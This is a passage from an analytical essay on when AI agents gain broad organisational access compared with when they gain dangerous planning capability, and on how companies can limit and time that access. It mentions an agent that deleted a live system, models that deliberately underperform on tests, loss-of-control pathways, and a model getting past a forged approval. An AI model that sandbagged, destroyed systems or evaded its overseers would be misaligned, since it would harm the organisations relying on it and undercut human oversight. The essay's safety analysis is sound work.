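Anthropic made the most substantial changes in response to warnings. It cut back standing access to model weights and customer data, and later ended live web access in its internal evaluations. Amazon required peer review for production access after the December outage but kept using agents. OpenClaw's developers fixed individual bugs but defended the default that lets the agent run commands without approval.

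Most of these changes limit what an agent can do, not what it can read. Peer review might have stopped Kiro from deleting a live system, but it would not have stopped the agent from reading the same code and documents. Such limits are a sensible way to prevent outages, but institutional knowledge comes mainly from reading, so a company could respond well to every accident without lengthening its buffer. Anthropic's cut in access to customer data is the clearest exception.

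### Partial views and withdrawn access

BNY's limit of one team per agent works only while the agents can't share what they read. Companies often connect agents, for example through a shared memory or a chat channel, because it is useful. But an administrator can look for such connections, and keeping two agents apart is much easier than proving that a model is aligned.

Knowledge is also only part of what a dangerous agent would need. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list access as one condition for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI, along with capability, autonomy, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They warn that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. An agent that has read every file but needs approval for each action would still have to get past the person approving it.

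A company can also withdraw access, which achieves more with a model than with a person. A dismissed employee remembers how the office works, but a model without its permissions and saved notes has to start again, unless its developer trained it on the company's records. Companies could therefore create a buffer on purpose by suspending an agent's access whenever its model changes and restoring it in stages. The repeated authorisation that Verma and Tkeshelashvili propose could work this way.

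The main drawback of pausing access is that somebody has to do it each time the model changes. OpenAI moves business workspaces to its newest models automatically, so a customer that wants a pause may have to disconnect the agent before the switch. Once the new model could read the mailbox, it would also soon have the information the pause had withheld. The pause would mostly give the customer time to test the model on invented data.

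### How to date D

Whether A or D comes first is an empirical question, and researchers could answer it better than they have so far. D is harder to identify, and Stix and colleagues concede that they can't say which capabilities would enable a loss of control, or at what level. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that technical progress is at least more predictable than its social effects. It cites a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, forecast the technology of the next few years remarkably well but its social effects much less well. D may therefore be easier to forecast than A, even though A is much easier to look up afterwards.

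Several existing measures are relevant, but none is enough alone. One is how long agents can work without help. In another May post, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues accepted that evidence was mounting that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods. They cited a Google demonstration in which a team of agents built an operating system, although the prompt ran to thousands of lines. But dangerous planning capability means succeeding against human opposition, and nobody was trying to stop those agents.

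Reliability is another. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others that recommends measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Errors add up over long plans. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a 20-step plan only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore bring about D quite suddenly.

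Simulated attacks probably come closest to measuring D directly. A simulation without defenders can give an earliest date, because a model that fails there is unlikely to succeed against active defenders. A simulation with active defenders can give a latest date. If one model passes the easier test in April and its successor passes the harder one in October, D probably lies between those dates. But D could be earlier than either test suggests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that models may deliberately do badly on tests, and that further training or better tools can add to their abilities afterwards.

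D may also depend on A, because a model that fails against a company's defenders as an outsider might succeed after reading their email. Testers could measure this by running the same exercise on a fictional company twice, with and without access to its records. The difference would show how much the model's ignorance protects the company. If the difference were small, losing the buffer would do little harm, and the argument would be much weaker.

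### How to date A

An ordinary firm can find A in its permission records once it has defined broad access. It might choose the first day that agents running on one model could read more than half of the company's mailboxes. It should record permission to read separately from permission to act, and note whether the agents share memory and whether they keep their access when the model changes. The number of employees using AI would be a poor measure of access, because a thousand people can use a chatbot that has no access to anything.

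Mailboxes are a less useful measure inside an AI developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests looking at "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. A could be the first day a model does such work with access to the systems involved, whether or not the public can use that model. Claude was doing this kind of work before Mythos Preview arrived, so A had very probably already passed at Anthropic.

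### Why the answer may differ between organisations

Suppose that in March a developer finishes the first model capable of dangerous planning, and releases it in June. Three organisations could then be in quite different positions.

| Organisation | When its agents got broad access | When it can use the new model | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Two years earlier | March | None, unless it holds the model back |
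| Marta's company | January | June | None |
| A cautious hospital | June of the following year | June | One year |

The developer is the most likely to have no buffer, because it gets the strongest model first and its agents already have broad access. Holding the model back, as Anthropic did for 24 hours, can restore a short buffer. Competition makes each extra day of delay harder to justify, particularly if the new model would speed up the developer's own research.

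Marta's company has no buffer either, but by June the developer's staff have used the model for three months. If they find serious failures and publish them promptly, the company can narrow the model's permissions before it arrives. Outsiders got some of this benefit from the 42 days before Mythos Preview's system card. A customer on the Pentagon's 30-day schedule would benefit less from other customers' experience, because few would have used the model for long.

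The company might also get a weaker model. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* expected developers to keep their full models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them. In that case, D could come much later for Marta's company than for the developer, giving the company more time to correct an early "allow all".

The hospital has the longest buffer but isn't necessarily the safest. Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, which they write as

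*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*).

Knowing whether the gap is growing or steady isn't enough to tell whether safeguards are adequate. The developer may have no buffer but monitor its agents closely. The hospital could have a year's buffer but nobody who would notice a forged approval, in which case even a poorly informed model's plan might work.
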